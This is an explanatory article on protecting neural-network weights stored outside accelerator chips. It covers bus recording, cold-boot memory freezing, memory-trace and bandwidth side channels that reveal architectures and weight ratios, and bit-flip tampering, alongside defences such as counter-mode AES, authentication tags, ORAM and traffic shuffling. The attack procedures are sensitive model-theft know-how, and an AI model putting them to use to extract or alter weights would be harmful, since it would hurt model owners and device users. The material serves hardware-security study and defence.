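# Protecting neural-network weights in off-chip memory: on-chip decryption, obfuscation and physical unclonable functions

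## Why do a neural network's weights sit outside the chip that runs them?

A neural network is a program that consists mostly of numbers called weights, which training adjusts. The network's architecture fixes which arithmetic operations happen and in what order, and the weights determine what those operations compute. Nearly all the work consists of multiplying inputs by weights and adding the products to a running sum. A language model does this billions of times for each word it produces. The weights stay constant during inference, which means running a trained network on new inputs.

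An accelerator is a chip, or a block within a larger chip, that does this multiplying and adding quickly and at low power. In a phone it is usually called a neural processing unit, or NPU. Phones, smart cameras, drones and cars carry accelerators so that they can run a network without sending their data to a datacentre. This gives users speed and privacy, but it means the network's owner ships a copy of the weights to everyone who buys the device.

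### Where the weights are

An accelerator uses three kinds of memory. SRAM sits on the same piece of silicon as the arithmetic units and is the fastest, but it normally needs six transistors per bit, so chips have little of it. DRAM is much denser and usually comes as a separate chip, but it loses its contents soon after the power goes off. Flash is slower still but keeps its contents without power, so devices store their models there between uses. *Dynamic Flow, Static Graph* (Huang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) gives typical phone capacities of 2 to 8 MB for fast on-chip memory, 8 to 16 GB for DRAM and 128 GB to 1 TB for flash, with speeds of about 60 GB per second for DRAM and 500 MB per second for flash. *Lever* (2026) gives a higher flash speed of 5 GB per second, which is still less than a tenth of the DRAM speed.

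A bus connects the chips. Its wires carry addresses and commands in one direction and data in both. When an application loads a model, the device copies the weights from flash into DRAM. The accelerator then fetches them over the bus a block at a time, uses each block, and overwrites it with the next.

Even a modest language model is too big for the local memory of the chip that runs it. A model with 7 billion weights takes up 3.5 GB when heavily compressed to 4 bits per weight. That is over 400 times the 8 MB of local memory in the accelerator of a Snapdragon 8 Elite, a recent phone chip, according to *Tandem* (Chen, Ni and colleagues, 2026). Google's Edge TPU, a small accelerator for embedded devices, also has roughly 8 MB, and Coral's *Edge TPU Compiler* page notes that the program itself takes some of that first.

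The weights also have to cross the bus repeatedly. A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and an ordinary dense model uses all its weights for every token. Chen and colleagues measured 2.9 GB of weight traffic per token on the Snapdragon, for a model smaller than the one in the example. At 60 GB per second, 3.5 GB takes about 58 milliseconds to arrive, so the example model could not exceed about 17 tokens per second however fast the arithmetic became. Moving the data also uses energy. Patel and Singh (2026), in *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models*, quote 1,300 to 2,600 picojoules for fetching 64 bits from external DRAM, against a few picojoules for one on-chip arithmetic operation, though these figures describe an older generation of chips. Because the chip has no room to keep a restored copy of the weights, any scheme that protects them in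 DRAM must undo the protection on every pass, at the speed of the bus.

More on-chip memory would let a chip hold more weights, but it also takes more power and area. In a simulated edge accelerator, *Kelle* (2025) found that doubling the SRAM from 4 MB to 8 MB raised power consumption by 29% and chip area by 26%. Even small language models need far more than that. *LLMET* (2026) studied a model with 1 billion weights, which take up about 486 MB at 4 bits, and found that DRAM accesses during text generation fell by more than 90% once the on-chip cache exceeded roughly 512 MB. It treats that capacity as an upper bound that a realistic edge chip could not reach. *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware* (Ma and Patterson, 2026) reports that Cerebras and Groq built very large datacentre chips full of SRAM to avoid DRAM, but both later had to add external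 DRAM when language models outgrew the chips.

Some designs instead keep the weights on the chip, writing them permanently into read-only memory that needs one transistor per bit. *TOM* (2026) calculates that a 7-billion-weight model fits in 1.75 GB if every weight is −1, 0 or 1, but *Selective ROM Weight Storage for Responsive LLM Control on Edge Robots* (2026) points out that the area of a single chip limits that design to small models. Very small networks can also fit inside a microcontroller. *TinyML Security* (Huckelberry, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) lists microcontrollers with between 340 KB and 1 MB of working memory. A network that fits entirely inside such a chip has no external weight traffic to protect.

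In-memory computing reduces the same bottleneck by doing the arithmetic inside or beside the memory cells that hold the weights, so the weights hardly move. Some versions use the electrical properties of the cells to multiply and add, and some use cells that keep their contents when the power is off. When the cells keep their contents, the threat moves from the bus to the chip that stores the model.

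### What a thief gains

*Survey of Attacks and Defenses on Edge-Deployed Neural Networks* (Isakov, Gadepally and colleagues, 2019) gives three reasons for stealing a model: the model was expensive to develop, having a copy makes the original easier to fool, and the copy may reveal something about the training data.

Training costs vary widely, even among models small enough for a phone. *Puro-2B* (Luo, Cui and colleagues, 2026) estimates that training Llama-3.2-3B, with about 3 billion weights, cost over $1.5 million in computing, and that repeating the training of the similar SmolLM3-3B would cost about $719,000. For a larger model of 32 billion weights, *Olmo 3* (2025) reports 56 days on 1,024 processors, or $2.75 million at rental prices. Anyone can download these three models, but their costs indicate what a proprietary model of the same size might have cost. However, Luo and colleagues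 trained their own 2-billion-weight model for less than $6,900, and it performed nearly as well as an established model of similar size. A company with an ordinary model therefore has less to lose from theft than the million-dollar figures suggest.

If an unusual model is stolen, the loss is greater than the cost of its final training run. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (2026), Denain and Wu put the final runs at 9.6% of research computing costs at OpenAI, 12.3% at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax. The rest went on experiments, synthetic data and models that were never released. A thief gets the product of all that research, but not the knowledge of how to repeat it.

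The second motive concerns adversarial inputs, which are images or other data with small, deliberate changes that make a network give a wrong answer. Someone who holds the weights can calculate which change to the input moves the output furthest, while someone who sees only the answers has to guess or build a substitute network. *Protecting On-Device AI Inference* (2026), a review, cites an experiment on models from mobile apps in which attacks with access to the model's internals succeeded 89.03% of the time, compared with 10.23% for attacks without it.

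There is evidence for the third motive, but it is narrower. Language models memorise some of their training text, and *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025) points out that a model can only reproduce such text because its weights encode it. Isakov and colleagues mention predictive keyboards that had memorised passwords and PIN codes. In *Approximating Language Model Training Data from Weights*, Morris, Yin and colleagues (2025) tried a more general reconstruction. They compared a model's weights before and after specialised training, then picked from a large public collection the texts that best explained the difference. A news classifier trained on these texts reached 80% accuracy, against 65% for randomly chosen texts and 88% for the expert benchmark. This shows that the kind of data used in training can be inferred from the weights,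 but the method finds public substitutes for that data and does not recover private records.

For many of these purposes, a rough copy is enough. Qaiss, Horvath and colleagues (2026), in *ML Models Are Not Ciphers*, observe that an attacker needs every bit of a cryptographic key but may be satisfied with a copy of a network that classifies about as well as the original. A defence that leaves most of the weights readable therefore needs more evidence that it works than one that hides them all.

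Thieves may also be able to steal a model without touching the hardware. *Protecting On-Device AI Inference* describes a survey of more than 200,000 Android apps that yielded 16,500 models, many directly from the application packages. Encrypting DRAM does not protect a model that is also stored unprotected in a downloadable file.

### How close the attacker gets

Isakov and colleagues sort attacks into five levels by the access they require, which provides a convenient scale for what follows. The term "side channel", which appears twice in the scale, means information that leaks through power use, radiation, timing or memory traffic instead of through the data itself.

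| Level of access | What the attacker reaches | Example against a neural network |
|---|---|---|
| Interface | The device's ordinary inputs and outputs | Send many queries and train a copy on the answers |
| Software side channel | The same, plus timing, cache behaviour or traffic volume | Work out layer sizes from the use of a shared cache |
| Physical side channel | Power use or radiation, measured near the device | Estimate weights from power measurements |
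| Board probing | The wires and memory chips on the circuit board | Record the model as it crosses the bus |
| Invasive attack | The circuits inside a chip, after opening its package | Read internal wires with a fine probe, or flip bits with a laser |

The first two levels need no physical contact, and an attacker can automate them. Board probing requires physical access to the device, and Isakov and colleagues assume that it leaves no trace. Invasive attacks usually require a specialised laboratory, often destroy the chip, and may use up several devices before one succeeds. The levels are less distinct than the table shows. Isakov and colleagues list cold-boot attacks, which read a memory chip shortly after it loses power, under board probing in one place and under invasive attacks in another. When the target is a separate DRAM chip, the attacker doesn't have to open a package, so cold-boot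 attacks seem to fit better under board probing.

Reading a memory bus is more intrusive than measuring a device's power use, but it is not necessarily harder, and it reveals far more. An attacker who reads an unprotected bus gets the exact weights during a single inference. By contrast, Qaiss and colleagues simulated an attacker with noise-free power measurements and found that 200,000 were too few to build an equally accurate copy of ResNet-18, a standard image classifier. The bus is therefore the obvious first target for someone who owns the device and wants its model.

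### The line around the chip

Most designs assume that everything inside the accelerator chip can be trusted and that everything outside it, including the memory chips and the bus, is under the attacker's control. *Secure Machine Learning Hardware* (Lee, Ashok and colleagues, 2024) uses this boundary to separate two scenarios, one in which the attacker can reach only the off-chip parts and one in which the chip itself is exposed.

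The attacker is often the customer. *SoK*, a survey of AI on mobile devices (Huang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), describes a shipped model as having left the boundary that its developer controls. Passwords and network firewalls cannot restore that control. Opening a chip's package and probing its fine internal wiring is expensive, so the designers of many products accept the risk and trust the chip's interior.

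The boundary between the trusted chip and the untrusted hardware around it is clearer for some attacks than for others. Board probing clearly happens outside the chip, and invasive attacks are excluded by assumption. Physical side channels are harder to classify, because a sealed chip may still draw a current that depends on the data inside. Packaging also makes the boundary less clear. Some high-end processors have their DRAM in the same package, with no exposed bus to tap, and Lee and colleagues note that some security designs treat this memory as trusted. They also warn about the host processor, the general-purpose processor that hands work to the accelerator. An attacker who controls its operating system may be able to read data that starts out on the host without attacking the accelerator.

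### Keys, ciphers and tags

Encryption turns readable data, the plaintext, into ciphertext, which should look random to anyone without the key. The key is a secret number, commonly 128 or 256 bits long, so a chip with no room for 3.5 GB of weights can easily keep the key in a register.

The simplest operation in the field is XOR, written ⊕. It compares two bits and gives 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. Applying the same bits twice restores the original:

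(*p* ⊕ *k*) ⊕ *k* = *p*

Suppose a 4-bit weight has the value 6, or 0110 in binary, and the secret bits are 1011. XORing the two gives 1101, which is stored in external memory. The chip later XORs 1101 with 1011 to recover 0110.

A stream cipher does this on a large scale. It expands a short key into a long run of random-looking bits, the keystream, and XORs it with the data. The keystream must be unpredictable, and no part of it may encrypt two different pieces of data. If one does, an attacker can XOR the two ciphertexts to cancel the keystream and get the XOR of the two plaintexts.

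A block cipher works on one fixed-size block at a time, using the key to mix its bits thoroughly. The standard one is AES, the Advanced Encryption Standard, which cryptographers have examined in public since the late 1990s. Its blocks are 128 bits long, enough for 32 of the 4-bit weights above. The two families overlap because a block cipher can produce a keystream by encrypting the numbers 1, 2, 3 and so on.

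Keeping the weights secret does not by itself stop an attacker from changing them. In the XOR example, an attacker who knows nothing of the key can flip the first stored bit, turning 1101 into 0101. The chip then recovers 1110, which in the usual signed notation is −2 instead of 6. To detect such changes, the chip or its designer computes a short value, called an authentication tag, from the data and a secret key. The tag is stored in memory beside the data. On each read, the chip recomputes the tag and rejects the data if the two tags differ. Without the key, an attacker can produce a matching tag for altered weights only by a very lucky guess.

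The defence is to keep only protected weights in flash, in DRAM and on the bus, and have the accelerator restore them inside the chip, just before use, with a secret that never leaves it. Isakov and colleagues recommend this against bus recording "if power requirements permit". For designs with tighter power limits, there are lower-power alternatives to standard encryption. One is the 2018 Trusted Inference Engine, which takes its secret from a physical unclonable function, a circuit whose output depends on random manufacturing variation.

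## What can an attacker learn from the memory and its wiring?

An attacker who can probe the board can copy unprotected weights without opening a chip. Encryption prevents this, but the attacker can still see which addresses the accelerator uses and when. That is often enough to work out the network's architecture, and on some accelerators it also reveals information about the weights.

### Recording the bus

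The most direct attack is to probe the wires between the accelerator and its DRAM and record all the traffic during one inference. Isakov and colleagues call this a simple attack. Zuo, Hua and colleagues (2020) also write, in *SEALing Neural Network Models in Secure Deep Learning Accelerators*, that someone who snoops on the bus can easily obtain the entire network.

The recording includes the addresses, so the attacker can put the weights back in their memory order. The attacker can also tell which data are weights, because the accelerator reads weights during inference but never writes them. The attacker still has to work out the number format and which layer each block of weights belongs to.

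Probes can send signals along wires as well as read them. Isakov and colleagues point out that an attacker could feed inputs straight to the chip, bypassing any software limits, and train a copy of the network on the outputs. They also warn that the accelerator must encrypt any intermediate results it stores in DRAM. Each of a layer's outputs is computed from a weighted sum of its inputs, so an attacker who records enough inputs and outputs can try to solve for the weights.

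### Freezing the memory

Cold-boot attacks exploit the way DRAM stores each bit, as a charge on a tiny capacitor. The charge leaks, so the chip has to refresh it many times a second. When the power goes off, refreshing stops, but the charge takes a little while to drain, and cold slows the draining.

Isakov and colleagues knew of no cold-boot attack on a neural-network accelerator in 2019. Won, Chatterjee and colleagues carried one out in *DeepFreeze* (2021), on a system built around the Intel Neural Compute Stick 2, a USB accelerator. They read the memory of the host, a Raspberry Pi, rather than the stick's, because Intel's OpenVINO software prepares the model in the host's memory before sending it to the accelerator. (They call this memory SRAM, though a Raspberry Pi's main memory is DRAM.) The attack got around encryption of the model files because OpenVINO must decrypt them before it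 can interpret them.

The team cooled the Pi's memory to −30 °C with an air duster, swapped the SD card for one of their own and restarted the machine. The Pi's start-up code turns the memory on without clearing it, so their program could copy out the old contents. The equipment cost less than $10. They recovered 99.96% of the data at −30 °C, 99% at −20 °C and only 62% at −10 °C. Repeating the attack barely helped, because the errors tended to fall on the same bits each time.

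A memory dump is a long run of unlabeled bytes, so Won and colleagues needed to know what a model looks like in memory. OpenVINO stores a model in two files. One describes the architecture in XML, a text format that marks the start and end of each item with tags, and the other lists the weights layer by layer as 32-bit numbers. They searched for the tags that open and close a network description, and repaired damaged text with a syntax checker and a dictionary. They used the description to work out how many weights to expect, then looked for a run of that many numbers that was not valid text and had values mostly between −5 and 5, the usual range for trained weights.

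That range also helped them repair errors. In a 32-bit number, one bit gives the sign, eight the exponent and 23 the digits. A wrong exponent bit can turn 0.5 into a number 39 digits long, which is easy to spot. The team halved any weight that was too large until it fell within the range, and doubled any that was implausibly small. They could not detect errors in the digits, but those usually change a weight very little.

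Researchers attacked six small image classifiers 100 times each and recovered the architecture every time. The copies lost at most 0.5% of the originals' accuracy. For one of the networks, LeNet-5, 97.66% of adversarial images transferred between the original and the copy. The copy was less useful for reconstructing training data, even at this low error rate.

Other cold-boot experiments have had much higher error rates, with about 1% of ones turning into zeros. When Won and colleagues simulated this, some copies lost 70% of their accuracy. They cut the loss to between 3% and 8% by knowledge distillation, which trains one network to imitate another's answers. For this they used the original model's answers to 10,000 unlabelled images from a different collection. A noisy copy is therefore still useful to an attacker who can also query the device. The range check would not work on weights compressed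 to 4 bits, because every pattern of bits would be a plausible weight, although a flipped bit would also do less damage.

Clearing the memory at start-up would block this version of the attack, but Won and colleagues note that a more advanced attacker could disable the clearing. If the accelerator alone could decrypt the weights, the host's memory would hold them only as ciphertext.

### What encryption leaves visible

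Memory encryption hides the data, but an ordinary DRAM chip still has to receive an address and a command to read or write. Someone watching the bus therefore learns the address of each request, whether it is a read or a write, and when it occurs.

Hua, Zhang and Suh showed in 2018 how much this reveals about a convolutional network, the usual kind for images. A convolutional layer slides small arrays of weights, called filters, across its input and produces a stack of grids, called feature maps, which become the next layer's input. The survey *Securing Deep Learning Hardware* (2026) describes the steps of the attack, and *Mitigating Reverse Engineering Attacks on Deep Neural Networks*, by Liu, Dachman-Soled and Srivastava, gives the equations.

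Suppose the input is a colour image 32 pixels wide and 32 high, with three colour values per pixel, and each number takes up one address. The bus might carry the following requests:

| Order | Request | Addresses | What the attacker can infer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Read | 1 to 3,072 | This is the image (32 × 32 × 3 values) |
| 2 | Read | 50,001 to 51,200 | The accelerator never writes here, so these are 1,200 weights |
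| 3 | Write | 3,073 to 15,616 | The layer's output has 12,544 values |
| 4 | Read | 3,073 to 15,616 | The accelerator is reading what it just wrote, so the next layer has begun |

The last row is a read-after-write dependency. A layer cannot start until it has the previous layer's output, so the first read from a freshly written address marks the boundary between the two layers. The attacker counts the input, weight and output addresses between two boundaries to get the size of each.

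These sizes restrict the shape of the layer. Let the input be *w* wide and *d* deep, the output *v* wide and *e* deep, and the filters *f* wide. Then:

input size = *w*² × *d*

number of weights = *f*² × *d* × *e*

output size = *v*² × *e*

*v* = (*w* − *f* + *p*) / *s* + 1

Here *p* is the padding added around the image and *s* is the stride, the number of pixels the filter moves at each step. In the example *d* is 3, so *f*² × *e* must be 400. Filters 5 wide with an output 16 deep satisfy this and make the output 28 wide. The other whole-number solutions give either a fractional width or an output far wider than the image. The attacker concludes that the layer has sixteen 5 × 5 filters, with a stride of 1 and no padding.

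If the layer also includes pooling, a step that shrinks the feature maps, several shapes may fit. The attacker can then use timing to narrow them down, because a layer's running time depends roughly on how many multiplications it does. If several candidates remain, the attacker trains each one and keeps the most accurate. Hua and colleagues cut the possibilities for AlexNet, an image classifier, to 24. Liu and colleagues repeated the attack on simulated memory traces from four smaller networks and found between one and eight candidates for each.

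The attack is harder on a graphics processor, which may break one layer into dozens of small programs and generates a lot of unrelated memory traffic. Hu, Liang and colleagues (2019) attacked an Nvidia processor in *Neural Network Model Extraction Attacks in Edge Devices by Hearing Architectural Hints*. Their attacker sees memory addresses and events on the link to the host, but no data. When they judged each small program by its timing and traffic alone, they misidentified about 30% of them. They then reconstructed the layers accurately by adapting a method from speech recognition, which uses the surrounding words to identify an unclear one. Knowing the architecture, without recovering any weights, raised the success rate of their targeted adversarial attacks to 75.9%, compared with 14.6% to 25.5% otherwise.

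This matters less if the architecture was already public. Won and colleagues observe that most deployed models are adapted from popular public networks rather than custom ones. For those models, the weights are the main thing left to protect.

It is also unclear how well these methods work on language models. *Securing Deep Learning Hardware* describes transformers, the kind of network language models use, as largely unexplored in side-channel research. The intermediate results for one token may be only a few thousand numbers, which an accelerator could keep on the chip. The attacker would then see fewer read-after-write dependencies, though the weights would still cross the bus in a regular order.

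### When the traffic depends on the data

So far, the attacker has learned only about the architecture. If an accelerator makes the same memory requests whatever the values of its weights and inputs, its memory traffic reveals nothing about those values. Isakov and colleagues conclude that memory traces reveal the architecture, but an attacker can steal the model itself from them only if the accelerator takes shortcuts that depend on the data.

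Skipping zeros is one such shortcut. Many networks use an activation function called ReLU, which replaces negative results with zero, and some accelerators save time by not writing the zeros to memory. Hua and colleagues exploited this in the second part of their attack. Suppose the attacker sends an image in which only one pixel is non-zero, with value *x*. A filter weight *w* and its bias *b*, a constant that the layer adds, then produce *wx* + *b*. As the attacker changes *x*, the number of writes changes at the point *x*₀ where the result crosses zero:

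*wx*₀ + *b* = 0, so *w*/*b* = −1/*x*₀

The attacker finds *x*₀ by binary search, halving the range of possible values at each attempt. If *x*₀ is 0.5, the weight is −2 times the bias. Repeating this for other weights gives their ratios to the bias, which greatly narrows the possibilities for the filter but leaves its overall scale unknown.

If the accelerator compresses its feature maps by skipping zeros, the architecture is harder to infer because the amount of traffic no longer equals the maps' full size. Shrivastava and Sarangi (2023), in *SparseLock*, describe an attack called HuffDuff that gets around this. The attacker feeds in images with a single bright pixel and counts the non-zero values that come out. A filter 5 wide normally spreads the pixel over five positions in each row, but a pixel at the edge reaches only three, and the next one in reaches four. The attacker moves the pixel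 inwards and notes where the count stops rising, which gives the filter's width.

Shrivastava and Sarangi reproduced the pattern with filters of width 3, 5 and 7 and on a small five-layer network. The signal was strongest in the first layer and faded in deeper ones. Encrypting the weights made no difference because it did not change the number of non-zero results. HuffDuff reveals filter sizes, while Hua's zero-skipping attack reveals ratios between weights.

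*Activation Functions Considered Harmful* (2025) shows a more serious leak in software running on a general-purpose processor. Some common implementations of activation functions access different memory locations depending on their input. The attack monitored those accesses to recover weights and biases from a network inside an SGX enclave, a protected area of memory on Intel processors. The attack does not carry over directly to dedicated accelerators. Lee and colleagues explain that an accelerator can compute functions such as ReLU in a circuit that always takes the same number of steps, so the attacker usually gets only coarse timing, such as the total time for a layer.

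### Bandwidth alone

Some secure memory designs also encrypt the addresses, so an attacker can see only how much data moves and when. In *Bandwidth Utilization Side-Channel on ML Inference Accelerators* (2021), Banerjee, Wei and colleagues tested whether an attacker can still learn about the network from this.

They built an accelerator on an FPGA, a chip with reconfigurable circuits, and added a counter to record how many bytes it read from memory. Software sampled the counter 250,000 times a second while the accelerator ran six image classifiers. This setup models an attacker who controls the host's software, but the researchers argue that any interface between an accelerator and its weights can leak in the same way. The accelerator loads each layer's weights in blocks, and the size and spacing of those blocks depend on the layer's dimensions.

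The attack found 73.9% of the boundaries between layers. It was much less reliable on deep networks with many similar layers. For ResNet-50, only a third of the boundaries it reported were real. When the researchers supplied the correct boundaries, their best classifier identified 95.3% of the layers, compared with 82.6% using only each layer's running time. An attacker without the correct boundaries would do worse, so the attack reveals much of the architecture but not all of it. The experiment did not recover any weights.

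### Hiding the traffic

Oblivious RAM (ORAM) is the standard way to hide addresses. It replaces each request with several requests to random-looking locations, and keeps moving the data so that repeated requests for the same item do not look alike. Someone watching the addresses learns nothing about which item the processor requested.

The protection requires many extra memory accesses. Liu and colleagues put the minimum at about log *N* accesses for each original one, where *N* is the number of addresses. A 3.5 GB model stored in 64-byte blocks has about 55 million addresses, so each access would become about 26 (using base-2 logarithms). The 7-billion-weight model, which could produce at most 17 tokens per second over a 60 GB/s bus, would then produce less than one token per second.

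ORAM also leaves the timing visible. If a layer requests 1,000 blocks in a burst and then pauses to compute, ORAM lengthens the burst, but the pause remains. Isakov and colleagues warn that these timings are still enough to reveal how the layers are connected, and Banerjee and colleagues' results support this.

In *Preventing Neural Network Model Exfiltration in Machine Learning Hardware Accelerators*, Isakov, Bu and colleagues (2018) proposed the Trusted Inference Engine, an early design that added timing countermeasures to low-power obfuscation of the weights. The accelerator can prefetch weights before it needs them, so that memory traffic no longer follows the computation closely. This takes space on the chip, and a buffer of a few megabytes can smooth out only short variations. Alternatively, the accelerator can fill quiet periods with fake accesses and discard the results. Fake accesses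 need little space but use energy and bandwidth, which is a drawback in a design meant to save power.

Banerjee and colleagues tested a strict version of this idea by modifying their accelerator to send requests of equal size at equal intervals, adding fake ones whenever it had nothing to fetch. Inference took 14.6% longer on average and 19.3% longer in the worst case. The boundary detector then produced so many false alarms that the attack failed. The designer has to balance the request rate, because a low rate delays real requests and a high one wastes bandwidth. An observer can still time the whole inference and, because the rate is constant, calculate an upper limit on how much data the model needed.

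Liu and colleagues reduced the overhead of hiding addresses by concentrating on the boundaries between layers. Around each boundary, their processor rearranges a small region of memory in a secret order. Every shuffle looks the same from outside, so the attacker cannot see exactly when one layer ends and the next begins. The design also scatters all the addresses once before the program runs and adds dummy accesses within the shuffled regions.

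In simulations of their four small networks, this multiplied the number of possible architectures by many orders of magnitude. Memory accesses rose by an average of between 4.5%, when each shuffle covered up to 64 addresses, and 39%, when it covered up to 512, but the increase reached 88% for one network. However, they assume that an attacker can recognise a shuffle, and each layer boundary has one, so the attacker can still count the layers. An uncertainty of a few hundred addresses is also small for a layer with millions of weights. Designers tend to choose round numbers for layer sizes, so an attacker might discard most candidate architectures without training them.

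In *DNNCloak*, Che and Wang argue that shuffling cannot hide read-after-write dependencies, because each layer must still read what the previous one wrote. They instead create false layer boundaries by splitting layers into a random number of smaller ones. Their accelerator also keeps a random portion of each feature map on the chip, so the memory traffic no longer reveals the map's true size. In their tests, convolutional layers averaged about three times as many memory accesses per millisecond as pooling layers, so the accelerator adds dummy accesses to pooling layers to hide the difference. Memory time fell to as little as 86% of the unprotected design's, probably because the on-chip buffer removed some of the traffic. A fair comparison would give the unprotected design the same buffer.

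According to Shrivastava and Sarangi, DNNCloak protects dense networks but not sparse ones, because splitting a layer does not hide how many of its results are zero. Their design, SparseLock, compresses and encrypts small blocks of data, then packs them into fixed-size bins. The accelerator always fetches a whole bin, so an observer cannot tell how many blocks it contains or how large each one is. They report that SparseLock performs about 47% better than DNNCloak, mainly because it compresses data more efficiently.

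SparseLock's security argument relies partly on the difficulty of working out a bin's contents from its size. Bin packing is hard in the worst case, but a typical neural network may still be easy to reconstruct, so the paper's statistical tests on the traffic are more relevant evidence. The accelerator can also fetch fixed-size bins at irregular times, so SparseLock would probably still need a steady request rate to stop an attacker who watches only the bandwidth.

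## How does an accelerator decrypt weights as it reads them, and what does that cost?

Designers usually add two units between the accelerator's memory interface and its on-chip buffers. One decrypts the data as they arrive, and the other checks authentication tags. Decryption adds little delay, because the decryption unit can do most of its work before the data reach the chip. The larger overheads are the extra memory traffic for the tags and the power and area of the cipher circuits.

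### From the memory to the multipliers

Most recent designs use AES in counter mode, which turns the block cipher into a source of keystream. Xuan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SeDA*, give the standard formula, which in simplified notation is:

*C* = *W* ⊕ *E_K*(address, counter)

*W* is a 16-byte piece of the weights, *C* is the ciphertext in external memory, and *E_K* is AES encryption with the secret key *K*. The address is where the piece is stored in memory. The counter, which many papers call a version number, goes up each time the accelerator writes to that address. To recover *W*, the accelerator encrypts the address and counter again with *E_K* and XORs the result with *C*.

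AES encrypts the address and the counter, not the weights themselves, to produce the keystream. The address gives each location its own keystream, and the counter changes it when new data replace old, because an attacker can cancel out a keystream that repeats.

Suppose the accelerator needs a 64-byte block, containing 128 weights of 4 bits each, from address 4,096:

1. The accelerator sends the read request.
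2. While the memory is responding, the AES engine encrypts four inputs, one for each 16-byte piece. These are the addresses 4,096, 4,112, 4,128 and 4,144, each combined with the counter. The result is 64 bytes of keystream.
3. The ciphertext arrives, and a row of XOR gates combines it with the keystream to recover the weights.
4. The tag unit recomputes the block's tag and compares it with the stored one.
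5. The weights go into the on-chip buffer and from there to the multipliers.

The accelerator can generate the keystream while it waits for memory because it already has the address and the counter when it sends the request. *Towards Secure and Efficient DNN Accelerators via Hardware-Software Co-Design* (Xuan, Xuan and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up to SeDA, lists an AES engine that takes 11 clock cycles per piece. At 1 GHz that is 11 nanoseconds, while DRAM usually takes several tens of nanoseconds to respond, so the keystream is ready before the data arrive. The only delay after that is one XOR.

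If AES decrypted the weights directly, it could not start until they arrived, so its 11 cycles would add to the delay of every access. Without an address or counter in the calculation, identical blocks of a model would also produce identical ciphertext, so an attacker could spot long runs of zeros.

### Detecting changes

The tag unit computes each tag from the ciphertext, the address and the counter. Including the address stops an attacker from moving a valid block and its tag to another location. Including the counter defends against replay, in which an attacker records a block and its tag, then later replaces newer data with them.

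This defence fails if the attacker can also restore the old counter. A general-purpose processor has too many counters to keep on the chip, so it stores them in DRAM and protects them with an integrity tree. It computes a short value from each group of counters, then another from each group of those values, and so on until one value, the root, remains. The root stays on the chip. If an attacker changes a stored counter, the root recomputed from it will no longer match the one on the chip. To check one block of data, the processor may have to fetch a tag, a counter and values from several levels of the tree. According to Shadab, Gandham and Lin (2025), neural-network accelerators rarely use such trees because they reduce performance too much.

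As in the earlier XOR example, an attacker with probes can flip chosen bits of an encrypted weight on the bus without knowing the key. Lee and colleagues describe other methods, including electromagnetic pulses and lasers aimed at the DRAM. A Rowhammer attack does not require touching the device, because a program can flip bits in a row of memory by accessing neighbouring rows often enough.

Flipping a few well-chosen bits can do a lot of damage. In an MIT doctoral thesis, Lee (2024) studied sparse networks, which save space by storing only the non-zero weights and their coordinates. Flipping a bit in a coordinate puts a weight in the wrong place. Using a search algorithm, Lee found that these networks were highly vulnerable to flips in less than 0.00005% of their parameter memory, which is fewer than 40 bits for 10 MB of parameters.

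Tampering can also reveal the weights if the attacker can see the network's outputs. Suppose a 4-bit weight in the last layer multiplies a positive input, and the attacker flips the weight's first stored bit. If that bit was 0, the weight falls by 8, for example from 6 to −2, and one of the network's output scores falls with it. If the bit was 1, both rise. The direction of the change reveals the bit, and the attacker can repeat this for the other three bits without learning the key. The attack requires precise output scores and would be much harder in earlier layers, where the effects of many weights mix. Even so, it gives a designer who cares only about secrecy a reason to use tags.

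### Why neural networks need fewer counters

Ordinary programs write to memory at unpredictable times and places, so the processor needs a separate counter for each block. A neural network's weights do not change during inference, so the accelerator can use one constant as the counter for all of them. It then has no counters to fetch and needs no tree to protect them.

This works as long as the weights stay the same. If the owner updates the model, the new weights must be encrypted with a different constant or key to avoid reusing the old keystream. The chip must also store which version is current, or an attacker could replace the whole model with an older one.

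The accelerator does write intermediate results to memory, but in an order the designer knows in advance. *GuardNN* (Hua, Umar and colleagues, 2022) showed how to protect these results without storing their counters. Its accelerator counts the inputs it has received and the times it has written results for the current input, and the two numbers together form the counter. For example, when the accelerator writes the third set of results for the seventh input, the counter is (7, 3). The first number rises with every input, so no pair repeats during a session, and the accelerator chooses a new memory key for the next session.

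To read the results back, the accelerator needs the same pair of numbers. The host processor schedules the layers, so it supplies the second number. If a malicious host supplies the wrong number, the accelerator computes the wrong keystream and recovers only noise. The host cannot make the accelerator encrypt two pieces of data with the same keystream, because it has no influence over the numbers used for writing.

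GuardNN's secrecy does not depend on trusting the host. The host chooses which operations to run, but no instruction makes the accelerator release data unencrypted. Hua and colleagues therefore conclude that GuardNN can keep data secret without tags, which are optional. By contrast, a protected program on an ordinary processor may be allowed to output secrets, so the processor must also prevent attackers from altering the program.

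This conclusion depends on GuardNN's intended setting, in which a remote user receives encrypted answers. A phone or camera gives its answers to its owner, who may be the attacker. If so, the bit-flipping method described above would work against encryption without tags.

The same four researchers had applied the idea to accelerators in general in *MGX* (2020). *Obsidian* (Banerjee, Wei and colleagues, 2024) explains that MGX stores no counters for the weights, because they are read-only, and generates the counters for intermediate results inside the accelerator. That leaves only the tags in external memory, and MGX reduces their number by having each tag cover a larger block. An 8-byte tag for every 64 bytes of data adds 12.5% to the memory traffic, but one for every 512 bytes adds only 1.6%. *MGX* reports a slowdown of less than 1% on several networks.

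Later simulations of MGX were less favourable. Xuan and colleagues ran 13 networks with MGX-style protection on two simulated accelerators, one based on Google's TPU v1 datacentre chip and the other on the NPU of Samsung's Exynos 990 phone chip. With 64-byte blocks, both were about 11% slower than without protection. With 512-byte blocks, the slowdown was 4.3% on the datacentre chip and 2.9% on the phone chip, but memory traffic was still roughly 9% to 10% higher than without protection, compared with an expected 1.6%. Xuan and colleagues attribute this kind of inefficiency to large blocks that do not line up with the data the accelerator needs.

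### Matching the tags to the data

An accelerator cannot hold a whole layer on the chip, so it divides the data into smaller arrays called tiles. MIT EECS's *Accelerating AI tasks while preserving data security* notes that each layer can divide its data differently. One layer may write its results in large square tiles, and the next may read the same data in narrow strips. To check a tag, the accelerator needs every byte of the authentication block, the data that the tag covers. If a strip crosses the edge of a block, the accelerator has to fetch the rest of the block.

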